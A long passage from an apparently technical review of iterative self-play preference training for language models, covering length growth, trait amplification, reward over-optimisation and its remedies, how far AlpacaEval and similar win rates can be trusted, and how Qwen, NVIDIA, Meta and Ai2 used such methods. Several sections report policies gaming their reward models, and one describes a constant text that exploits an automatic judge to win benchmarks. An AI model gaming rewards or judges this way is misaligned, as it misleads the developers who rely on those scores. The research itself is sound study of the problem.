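Without a length penalty, answers can grow much longer than SPPO's. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter relative of Mistral, with a fixed 34-billion-parameter reward model as labeller. The first round used answers from a public dataset, and the policy wrote its own from the second round on. Under ordinary iterative DPO, answers grew from about 1,400 characters to 5,600 by round three and contained what the paper calls "meaningless repetition".

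Their remedy changes the DPO loss from round two onwards. In the notation used earlier for DPO, it becomes

−log σ(β[r(w) − r(l)] + α(length of w − length of l))

with lengths in tokens and α set to 0.02. Suppose the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser. At the start of a round, the length term is 2, so the loss is already low and the pair gets a weight of 0.12 instead of the usual 0.5. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88. Training therefore pushes over seven times as hard on a short winner as on an equally short loser's rival. The winner never becomes the loser, so a labeller that nearly always chose the longer answer could still make the policy more verbose.

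The table compares the methods. Ordinary DPO here means training on the first round's pairs alone.

| Method | AlpacaEval LC | AlpacaEval raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| Ordinary DPO | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The penalty does what it should to length. Answers averaged 2,058, 1,938 and 2,045 characters after the three rounds, and the LC win rate was five points higher than without the penalty. (The text of the paper gives iterative DPO's LC win rate as 12%, which appears to be the gap between its raw and LC win rates.)

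On Arena-Hard, neither iterative method beat ordinary DPO, despite LC gains of 16 and 21 points on AlpacaEval. GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.7% after round one to 65.8% after round three, even with the penalty, while the labeller's average score for the policy's answers rose throughout. Re-ranking 64 answers and keeping the best still raised the LC win rate, to 61.6%. The best-of-16 argument would therefore imply that this policy was not over-optimised either, although two rounds of training had made it worse at mathematics and no better on Arena-Hard.

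The policy may have done worse on GSM8K because it lost some skill at mathematics while learning to chat, so the fall does not prove that it was exploiting its labeller. But the results show that controlling length does not fix other problems. Rafailov and colleagues also found that when they added a length penalty to ordinary DPO, the win rate still peaked and fell, perhaps even more sharply than without it.

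An answer's length predicted its log-ratio best in small models and in policies that were still close to the reference. Longer answers can therefore be an early effect of training as well as a symptom of training for too long.

### Traits that grow from round to round

Changes in tone can build up just as changes in length can, but they are harder to measure. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone or cynicism about people, then repeatedly trained them on their own answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

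Roe and colleagues used no labeller to compare answers in their DPO experiments. They always marked the newest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, to represent users who consistently prefer the latest model. When each cycle continued from the previous model, the traits they illustrate grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The answers mostly remained coherent, although sentences became very short. One model with the mystical trait wrote, "You aren't the storm. You're the shore."

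Amplification mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the original model. The exception was a setup with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, where the trait grew until the second cycle and then stopped. Imitation training, in which models learned to copy the previous model's answers without seeing any rejected answers, seldom amplified traits. It did so in 12 of the 270 runs in one set.

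SPPO doesn't inherently favour newer answers, since both answers in a pair come from the same policy. A trait would grow only if PairRM favoured it or something that usually came with it. If PairRM scored cheerful answers slightly higher, the most cheerful of the five would win a little more often, and the next round's samples would be more cheerful.

The experiments on restarting are more directly relevant. Policies that continued from their predecessors did worse than those that restarted from the original model, both when Roe and colleagues used DPO and when Wolf and colleagues used PPO. SPPO could train the original model on each round's new pairs, but a different policy would have generated those pairs, and the trained policy might lose some of the gains that it now carries forward.

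### Remedies that change the reward

#### Several reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In one version, an answer receives the lowest of its five scores, so the policy cannot exploit a flaw in a single proxy. Another version averages the scores and subtracts a penalty for disagreement between them. Even with a quarter of the training labels reversed, both versions eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. With PPO, they also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced the gain.

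Wolf and colleagues combined proxies from different rounds. Averaging their scores did not clearly beat using only the latest proxy when the proxies had 70 million parameters, but ensembles did much better with 160 million.

An ensemble offers less protection against errors that all its members share. For example, five labellers trained on the same comparisons may all favour long or confident answers. Taking the lowest estimate also means that two answers' chances of beating each other may not add up to 1, as SPPO's constant-sum game and its theorem require. If two labellers give A a 70% and a 40% chance of beating B, the lowest estimates are 40% for A and 30% for B. Averaging the probabilities would keep the total at 1, but one badly mistaken labeller could still mislead the policy.

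#### Penalties that change during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues look for exploits during training. Their method, Dynalize, uses a variant of GRPO rather than self-play pairs. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's answers with their reward scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one habit at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list and subtracts half a point of reward for each habit it finds. Habits drop off the list when they no longer turn up.

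The experiments used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained for 200 steps on two tasks with reward models that had learned from human preferences. Separate benchmarks measured quality. The final scores are averages over the last 50 steps.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
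| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward score rose throughout, while both benchmarks peaked and then declined. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Re-ranking would do little to remove a word repeated this often, because nearly all the candidates would contain it.

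Stopping at the best checkpoint would have recovered about two-thirds of the final difference in counselling and 60% in stories, but developers would need a trustworthy benchmark to know when to stop. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark. The final advantage was about the same when another model, Kimi K3, was the judge, so the result does not seem to depend on using the same model for both roles.

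Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the winner avoided the known habits and the loser showed at least one, then trained a new policy against the repaired model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the new policy exploited mostly different habits. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and did not indicate either failure.

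This seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' finding that retraining narrows the gap. But Wolf and colleagues used a gold model to judge new answers every round, whereas Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, on pairs built from the old reward model's scores and the list of habits. Those pairs trained the reward model on known exploits but added no new human judgements of the policy's answers.

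Self-play could use evolving penalties by lowering an answer's estimated win rate before choosing the pair. Each SPPO round would require checking about 100,000 answers, nearly as many as in the whole 200-step run. Dynalize's checking model has 35 billion parameters, compared with PairRM's 0.4 billion, so much of the compute saved by using a small labeller would be lost.

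## How far the reported win rates can be trusted

An AlpacaEval score depends not only on the policy but also on the prompts, the opponent's answers, the judge and the adjustment for length. A flaw in the evaluation that shifts every policy's score by the same amount makes the win rates themselves misleading, but doesn't change the measured gains between rounds. If the flaw's effect grows as training continues, it is worse for studies of self-play, because it can be mistaken for progress.

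### What the length adjustment removes

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt:

P(policy wins) = σ(a + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + c × γ)

Here a is the overall difference in quality between the policy and the opponent. Δ is the difference in length between their answers to the prompt, s is the standard deviation of these differences across prompts, and φ is the strength of the length effect. γ is the prompt's difficulty, and c is how much that difficulty matters for this policy. The LC win rate is the average prediction over all 805 prompts with the length term set to zero.

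In an invented example, a is −0.5, φ is 0.6, the prompt has γ = 0, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the regression predicts a win with probability 0.49. Without the length term, the probability is 0.38.

The adjustment for length removes any advantage associated with longer answers, whether or not the extra text is useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, from the amount of information in an answer, which does. A policy that learns to include a missing step may therefore lose credit, as may one that learns to pad.

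To test the length adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4-Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled (LC) win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The effect remained large for some models. Claude 2.1, for example, had an LC win rate of 18.2% when told to be concise and 30.3% when told to be detailed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports LC win rates from 23% to 29% for a single Llama 3 8B policy, depending only on the length it was told to aim for.

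That six-point range is larger than SPPO's gain in any round after the first in its original evaluation. But the Llama model's answers grew only about 5% longer between rounds one and three, so leftover length effects probably explain little of its later gains.

### Answers several times the usual length

The win rate of Tsai and colleagues' Mistral-based DNO policy is harder to judge because its answers averaged 7,506 characters after round three. Among the 20 leaderboard models whose answer lengths Dubois and colleagues list, the longest average is 2,616 characters.

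The tanh function flattens quickly, reaching 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.995 at three. If a policy's answers are at least three standard deviations longer than the opponent's on every prompt, the length term is nearly constant, and the regression cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality. For example, a quality term a = −0.5 with a length coefficient φ = 0.6 would predict the same verdicts as a = 0.1 with φ = 0, but the length-controlled (LC) win rate would be 38% with the first pair and 52% with the second. Dubois and colleagues add a mild penalty on φ, which favours the second pair, so the LC win rate still includes the benefit of length.

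Whether this happened with Mistral depends on how much its answer lengths varied, which Tsai and colleagues do not report. The adjustment barely changed its win rate, which was 18.5% raw and 18.4% LC.

The penalty on φ limits how much a model can raise its length-controlled (LC) win rate by giving very short answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where the full answer did well. Without the penalty, the regression attributed the losses to shortness, and adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. With the penalty, the adjusted win rate still reached 12.2%. Runaway answers may have raised the LC win rates of some DNO runs in the same way.

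### One policy, two judges

The released Llama 3 8B SPPO policy has a length-controlled win rate of 38.77% with one GPT-4 judge configuration and 44.79% with another. The judge may not account for the whole difference, because the answers in the second evaluation were also slightly longer, averaging 2,128 characters instead of 2,066.

Chen and colleagues' own S-SPPO policies give a cleaner comparison. Each policy's average answer length is the same in both evaluations, so the two judges probably evaluated the same answers.

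| S-SPPO policy | Older configuration, LC | Newer configuration, LC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, round 1 | 24.28 | 28.34 | 4.06 |
| Mistral, round 2 | 28.22 | 34.89 | 6.67 |
| Mistral, round 3 | 30.84 | 36.13 | 5.29 |
| Llama, round 1 | 31.33 | 38.18 | 6.85 |
| Llama, round 2 | 37.07 | 44.77 | 7.70 |
| Llama, round 3 | 40.95 | 47.46 | 6.51 |

The newer configuration gives higher scores throughout, but the rounds rank in the same order under both. The size of the gains is less consistent, with Mistral improving by 3.9 points in round two under one configuration and by 6.6 under the other.

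Judges from different companies can also rank models in the same order and still give them different win rates. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, and all three produced the same ranking. But GPT-4-0613's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo was 30.2% with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. Matching rankings are also easier to get for these five models because they differ much more in quality than models from successive rounds of one training run.

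### One policy, two opponents

After three rounds of DNO, Tsai and colleagues' Llama policy wins 45.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 70.2% against the older GPT-4-0613, after length adjustment. The Bradley–Terry formula suggests a way to convert one score into the other. Dividing the policy's odds of beating GPT-4-0613 by its odds of beating GPT-4o should give GPT-4o's odds of beating GPT-4-0613. The answer ought to be the same for every policy, but applying the formula to four models in the DNO study gives these estimates:

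| Model used for the conversion | Implied win rate of GPT-4o over GPT-4-0613, from LC scores | From raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68% | 75% |
| Same model after three rounds of DNO | 74% | 76% |
| Same model after ordinary DPO | 77% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 64% | 76% |

No single conversion between win rates against GPT-4o and win rates against GPT-4-0613 fits all the models. The raw scores agree well except for ordinary DPO, but the length-controlled (LC) scores imply values from 64% to 77%. The order of the models can also change with the opponent. Ordinary DPO is 4.4 LC points behind Llama 3.1 70B against GPT-4o but 11.2 points ahead of it against GPT-4-0613.

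Whether a training round counts as an improvement can depend on the opponent. In the third round of DNO on Mistral, the raw win rate rose by 5.1 points against GPT-4o but fell by 2.3 points against GPT-4-0613.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this more widely by ranking 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, using each in turn as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models kept their rank from one ranking to another.

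### How much chance can explain

With 805 prompts, the standard error of a raw win rate is at most 1.8 percentage points. SPPO's raw win rate on Llama rose from 35.98% to 39.85% in round three, a gain of 3.9 points, or about 31 prompts. If the two scores were independent, the gain would not be statistically significant.

A paired analysis, which uses only the prompts on which the verdict changed, could reach a different conclusion. If every verdict is a plain win or loss, a net gain of 31 wins is significant at the 5% level when fewer than about 250 verdicts changed. Two unrelated policies with these win rates would receive different verdicts on about 380 prompts. Policies one round apart are probably more alike, so the gain may well be significant. Checking this requires the verdict on each prompt. AlpacaEval's default judge returns probabilities instead of plain wins, which changes the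 threshold.

AlpacaEval reports a much smaller standard error for the length-controlled (LC) win rate, at most 0.26 points in Tsai and colleagues' evaluations. They point out that this is the error of the regression fit and excludes variation from the choice of prompts. Using it to compare rounds would make nearly every gain look significant.

AlpacaEval's prompts also overlap slightly with the training data. Tsai and colleagues found 13 of its 805 instructions word for word in UltraFeedback, the source of prompts for both SPPO and their own runs. Even if training turned all 13 from losses into wins, the raw win rate would rise by only 1.6 points. Tsai and colleagues did not search for near-duplicates.

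### A constant answer with a record score

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted the same text as the answer to every prompt. The text answered none of the questions but exploited a weakness in how the judge processes its input. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It also scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

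Zheng and colleagues designed the text without using the benchmarks' prompts. Because the text was short, the length adjustment raised its score from 76.9% to 86.5%. Texts that relied only on persuasion, through self-praise or requests for a high mark, won less than 1% of the time.

A high win rate therefore does not establish that answers are good, so someone has to read a sample of them. The attack gives little reason to doubt the gains between rounds of SPPO, because PairRM supplies the training signal, the benchmark judge plays no part in training, and a policy is very unlikely to produce such a text by chance. The risk is somewhat greater in the DNO study, where GPT-4o is both labeller and judge, but a policy that had learned to produce one would be easy to spot from its answers.

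### When the judge shares the labeller's taste

A judge can also favour a policy because the policy learned from the judge or from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B to imitate each set of answers. They then compared these copies two at a time, using both of the models whose answers the copies were trained on as judges.

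The leakage score is the percentage by which a student model's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers as judges. The score was 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini. If the bias were equal on both sides, each student would win about 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other's. The score was close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends on which models are involved.

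The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell to 8.9% when the judges were closely related to the teachers and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related. In a separate test, removing style or format features from the answers roughly halved the leakage. Much of the judge's preference therefore seems to be for a familiar writing style.

The method of training matters even more for self-play. In one experiment, the student wrote two answers to each prompt, the teacher only chose between them, and the student trained on the pairs with DPO. This is much closer to SPPO than imitation is. The leakage score was 5.2% on average and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. In the symmetrical case, a score of 2.7% would correspond to win rates of about 51% with one judge and 49% with the other.

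In SPPO the connection is even more distant, because GPT-4 supplied only some of the ratings used to train PairRM, so leakage probably adds little to SPPO's win rates. DNO also trains on the teacher's own answers, which makes it more like imitation. In Tsai and colleagues' runs, a GPT-4o answer was the winner in between 23% and 67% of the new pairs in each round.

Leakage could affect the gains between rounds as well as the win rates in each round. Li and colleagues measured it after a single stage of DPO, whereas self-play applies the same labeller's preferences again in every round. If the effect accumulates, it raises the win rates of later policies more than those of earlier ones. Scoring every round with a judge unrelated to the labeller would show whether the gains persist.

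Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs that included an answer from a model trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring that model's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other one. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

### Circular verdicts

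A judge's preferences can form cycles, just as a labeller's can. Xu and colleagues looked for cycles among three models' answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 4.0% of prompts had a cycle when the models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, between 21% and 23% of prompts had a cycle, whichever models were compared. Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were little more consistent than chance.

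Judges' preferences can form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, partly because judges react to the order of the answers. Averaging the verdicts from both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. But some cycles remained even on prompts where the order made no difference to its preference.

Averaged over all prompts, the win rates among the 20 models contained no cycles, but a milder inconsistency remained. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude, but it won 72%.

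An error of four points would be large in a comparison between rounds. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are most common among models of similar quality, and successive policies from one run are close in quality. Testing against a single opponent cannot reveal cycles, because win rates against one model always produce a ranking. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. For a three-round run, this means only ten pairs among the starting model, the three trained policies and the usual opponent.

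### Agreement with human rankings

The best argument for trusting AlpacaEval is that it ranks models much as people do on Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Dubois and colleagues compared the two rankings for 38 models and found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.98 with length control and 0.94 without it. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models, using a version of the Arena ranking that controls for style, and found correlations of 0.95 with length control and 0.81 without it.

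These correlations are high partly because the models vary so much in quality. Kendall's correlation is another measure, based on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order. Xu and colleagues' value of 0.82 means that the rankings disagree on about 17 of the 190 pairs. They are most likely to disagree on models of similar quality, such as those from two successive rounds that score a few points apart. Comparing every model with every other, as Xu and colleagues recommend, raised the Kendall correlation to 0.86.

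The 0.98 figure also applies only to the default judge and opponent. Tsai and colleagues changed both, and say the figure does not apply to their results. Arena votes are an imperfect standard too, because visitors may respond to surface features and miss factual errors.

A correlation across many developers' models may also not hold for a particular training method. In Dubois and colleagues' leaderboard comparison, three models have PairRM in their names, including Snorkel's, and all three fell eight places under length control. This is a reason for caution about raw win rates for policies trained with PairRM. The high correlation across 38 models does not rule out a similar problem with something other than length.

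Human evaluation of the trained policies would be more informative than another automatic benchmark. Tsai and colleagues report no human study, and Chen and colleagues rely on automatic benchmarks. If people preferred the third-round policy to the first-round one 55% of the time, about 780 independent comparisons would be enough to detect that preference four times out of five.

### What papers from 2026 use

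Chen and colleagues, Tsai and colleagues, and Fu and Xue still report AlpacaEval win rates in 2026, but their judges and opponents differ. Chen and colleagues also report results on MT-Bench, GSM8K and the original version of Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.97 between Arena-Hard and human votes on difficult prompts, but that correlation is across different models.

Other work from 2026 relies more on tests of a particular subject, such as safety or counselling. Tests such as GSM8K and IFEval avoid preference leakage and circular verdicts because a program can check the answers, but they do not measure which of two good answers a person would prefer.

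## Use in released models

Alibaba trained Qwen2, a family of open-weight models released in 2024, with a method very similar to SPPO. According to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the policy generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs before the next cycle. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) from NVIDIA, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) from Meta, and *Tulu 3* (2024) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) describe related methods.

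| Model | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | Training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | The current policy | A reward model | One DPO stage on fixed data, then an unstated number of rounds |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Several intermediate versions of the model | Programs and answer keys where possible, otherwise a language model and later a reward model | One DPO stage, then three rounds with another loss |
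| Llama 3 | Two different models for each prompt, mostly from the latest round | People | Six rounds |
| Tülu 3 | A pool of other models, and sometimes the policy | GPT-4o | One DPO stage |

### Rounds in the 2024 models

The Qwen team doesn't report the number of online rounds or any scores before and after them, so their account confirms that a major developer used the method, but not what effect it had. They also used a special optimiser to limit the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities during preference training. The drops in GSM8K accuracy under iterative DPO are an example of this loss.

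NVIDIA reports scores by round. After one stage of DPO on 160,000 pairs, it ran three rounds of reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) on a dataset of 300,000. DPO always pushes the winner's implied probability of winning towards 1, whereas RPO pushes it towards the probability implied by the reward model's scores. If the winner scores 0.2 higher than the loser, the target is 0.55, and if it scores 3 higher, the target is 0.95. Like SPPO, RPO therefore uses the size of the labeller's preference.

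| Test | After imitation | After DPO | RPO round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (corrected version) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

As in the SPPO runs, most of the gain comes in the first round, which accounts for 16.5 of the 18.2 points gained on IFEval and 2.6 of the 3.8 on GSM8K. NVIDIA writes that the model "keeps improving" with further rounds, but its HumanEval score falls in round two and its MT-Bench score falls in round three. The HumanEval drop amounts to four of 164 problems. That drop and most of the other changes after round one are small enough to be due to chance.

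These rounds were probably not self-play, because NVIDIA describes a single dataset for RPO and mentions no new answers between rounds. It says that each round started from the previous checkpoint, which also became the new reference policy. The runs are therefore closer to Kim and colleagues' control, which reused old pairs with a newer reference policy. The large jump in round one also coincided with a new loss and almost twice as many pairs, so it cannot be attributed to repetition.

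Nemotron-4 got new training answers only when a new checkpoint was aligned. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B wrote the data for aligning an early checkpoint, and the resulting model wrote the data for the next one. Each new checkpoint also had more pretraining, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better data.

NVIDIA first used a language model to compare the answers, and kept only pairs on which it gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. But on hard chat comparisons in RewardBench, this kind of labeller was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, while NVIDIA's own reward model was right 87% of the time. NVIDIA therefore used the reward model to label the later datasets.

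#### People as labellers in Llama 3

Meta's six rounds resemble Anthropic's weekly rounds more than they resemble SPPO. Annotators compared two answers and rated how strongly they preferred one on a four-level scale. Meta trained only on pairs rated at the top two levels. Each round used the newest pairs for DPO and all the pairs so far to retrain the reward model.

For each prompt, Meta sampled between 10 and 30 answers from the latest policy and used the reward model to pick the best one. It then trained the next policy to imitate that answer. The rejected answers were not used in this step. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval.

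Human labelling gets harder as the policy improves. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of pairs annotators called nearly equal rose sharply over the 14 weekly batches of comparisons that Meta collected. Labelling also gets harder for a model, but its labels may not show uncertainty as the annotators' ratings did.

#### A few of the policy's own answers in Tülu 3

Ai2 trained Tülu 3 without repeated rounds of preference optimisation, but tested several design choices that also arise in self-play. Of the 271,409 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, 19,444 came from a set in which the policy wrote one of the two answers. Including such pairs gave a better average score than using only other models' answers.

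The choice of labeller made little difference. Ai2 had five language models label responses to the same 10,000 prompts, and the resulting policies averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 across its tests. The number of different prompts mattered more. Adding new prompts improved overall results, but making six times as many pairs from the same 64,000 prompts did not. This gives some support to the suspicion that part of the gains in SPPO's later rounds come from new prompts.

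### Preference pairs in Olmo 3

Ai2 was still using preference pairs in December 2025, but the policy wrote few if any of the answers. For Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 prompts answered by two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. The larger model's answer was always marked as the preferred one, without a labeller comparing the two. Ai2 calls this delta learning because it relies on the difference between the answers rather than on the quality of either.

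Ai2's main evidence is a comparison of DPO with imitation. Training an early version of Olmo 3 to imitate the larger model's answers lowered its average on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5. Training the same early version with DPO to prefer those answers over the smaller model's raised the average to 72.9.

For the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 combined delta learning with pairs labelled by a GPT model. It first tried to improve the older Tülu-style dataset by having stronger models write the answers, but the average score was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data. Ai2 suspected the answers had all become too good to differ much. Adding weak models to the pool and always using the worst answer as the loser raised the average to 57.4, and adding the delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4.

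This is awkward for self-play, where both answers come from the same policy and are likely to be close in quality. SPPO widens the gap by taking the best and worst of five answers, but only as far as the policy's own variation allows. On the other hand, a policy's own bad answers contain mistakes that it actually makes, while a much smaller model may make mistakes that the policy no longer makes. None of the datasets in Ai2's comparison consisted only of the policy's own answers, so it does not show which consideration matters more.

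Two later papers found problems with pairs of this kind. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before, and the rate stayed high through the next stage. Training only on the GPT-labelled pairs caused less sycophantic agreement than training only on the delta-learning pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tried other combinations of strong and weak models on prompts from an older Ai2 dataset and found consistently low performance, so a difference in strength is not enough by itself for good results.

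#### What came after DPO

Olmo 3 then went through online reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates new answers throughout training and a reward for each one guides the updates. Programs checked answers to mathematics, coding and formatting tasks. For open-ended chat, Qwen3 32B scored each answer between 0 and 1. The algorithm was a modified GRPO without a KL penalty.

| Model | Test | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
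|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | AlpacaEval LC | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | AlpacaEval LC | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| | AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | AlpacaEval LC | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| | AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the largest chat model's AlpacaEval score by almost 10 points and raised its AIME score by almost 35, and Ai2 still released the model. A developer who accepts that trade-off has less use for a method whose best results are on AlpacaEval.

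Ai2 also tested DPO and reinforcement learning separately on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which few developers do. The average on ten tests was 70.1 after imitation alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with both. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that the preference pairs improved the model in ways that reinforcement learning alone did not.

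### Self-comparison without pairs

Some recent models still compare a policy's own answers with each other but no longer turn them into preference pairs. Alibaba had moved in this direction by December 2024. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes an online stage that uses GRPO with a reward model and eight answers per prompt, replacing the previous generation's DPO on the best and worst answers.

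NVIDIA's version is closer to SPPO because its labeller compares answers two at a time. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. The labeller is a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that NVIDIA trained mainly on human preferences. It reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a score from 1 to 5, and ranks them on a six-point scale.

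NVIDIA arranges the 16 answers to each prompt in a circle and compares each with its neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The labeller's ranking breaks ties, so if both answers score 4 but the labeller slightly prefers the first, their scores might become 4.5 and 3.5. An answer's reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons, and GRPO trains the policy on these rewards. The latest policy generates the answers for each batch of prompts, so there is no wait for a round to end.

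NVIDIA justifies the large labeller by citing research in which models that reason before scoring generalised better than Bradley–Terry reward models and were harder to exploit. During training, the policy wrote longer and longer reasoning before its answers, although the labeller was given only the answers. To control length, NVIDIA added a bonus for answers that were shorter than others to the same prompt, and an extra reward for short answers of high quality. This cut verbosity by 30% without lowering accuracy.

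*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same labelling model but compares all pairs of answers to get a better training signal. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), training on human preferences is a separate stage after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and software engineering.

By October 2026 NVIDIA had dropped self-comparison from its newest recipe. It had trained an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, by comparing the policy's answers with one another in a circle. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the labeller instead compares every answer with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 31B and averages its scores on several rubrics (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). Because the opponent no longer changes with the policy, the training is no longer self-play and the theory of Nash equilibria does not apply. In describing the change, NVIDIA gives no reason for it and reports no test of the two formats.

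This training also now produces an "alignment teacher", one of several specialist models, instead of acting directly on the final model. The final model writes an answer, and the relevant teacher's probability for each token determines whether training makes that token more or less likely. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA added this step, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, when it redesigned the Nemotron 3 Super pipeline. Like self-play, it trains the model on its own newly generated answers, but the teacher provides a signal for every token instead of one judgement on the whole answer.

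### Reasons for moving to online reinforcement learning

Some tasks, such as coding, can be checked without a reward model. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on code data that the model had generated itself, this did not help and could even make the model worse. Meta then ran the generated programs and used the results as "a source of truth". Running tests avoids most of the biases of a reward model like PairRM, although a policy may still exploit gaps in the tests.

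Developers also want to train on many kinds of task at once. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that this was more stable than training on tasks in sequence and less prone to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. Ai2 similarly found that training Olmo 3 on formatting instructions alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, while a mixture of tasks kept both high. GRPO suits such mixtures because it needs only a number for each answer, whether it comes from a program, a rubric or a labeller.

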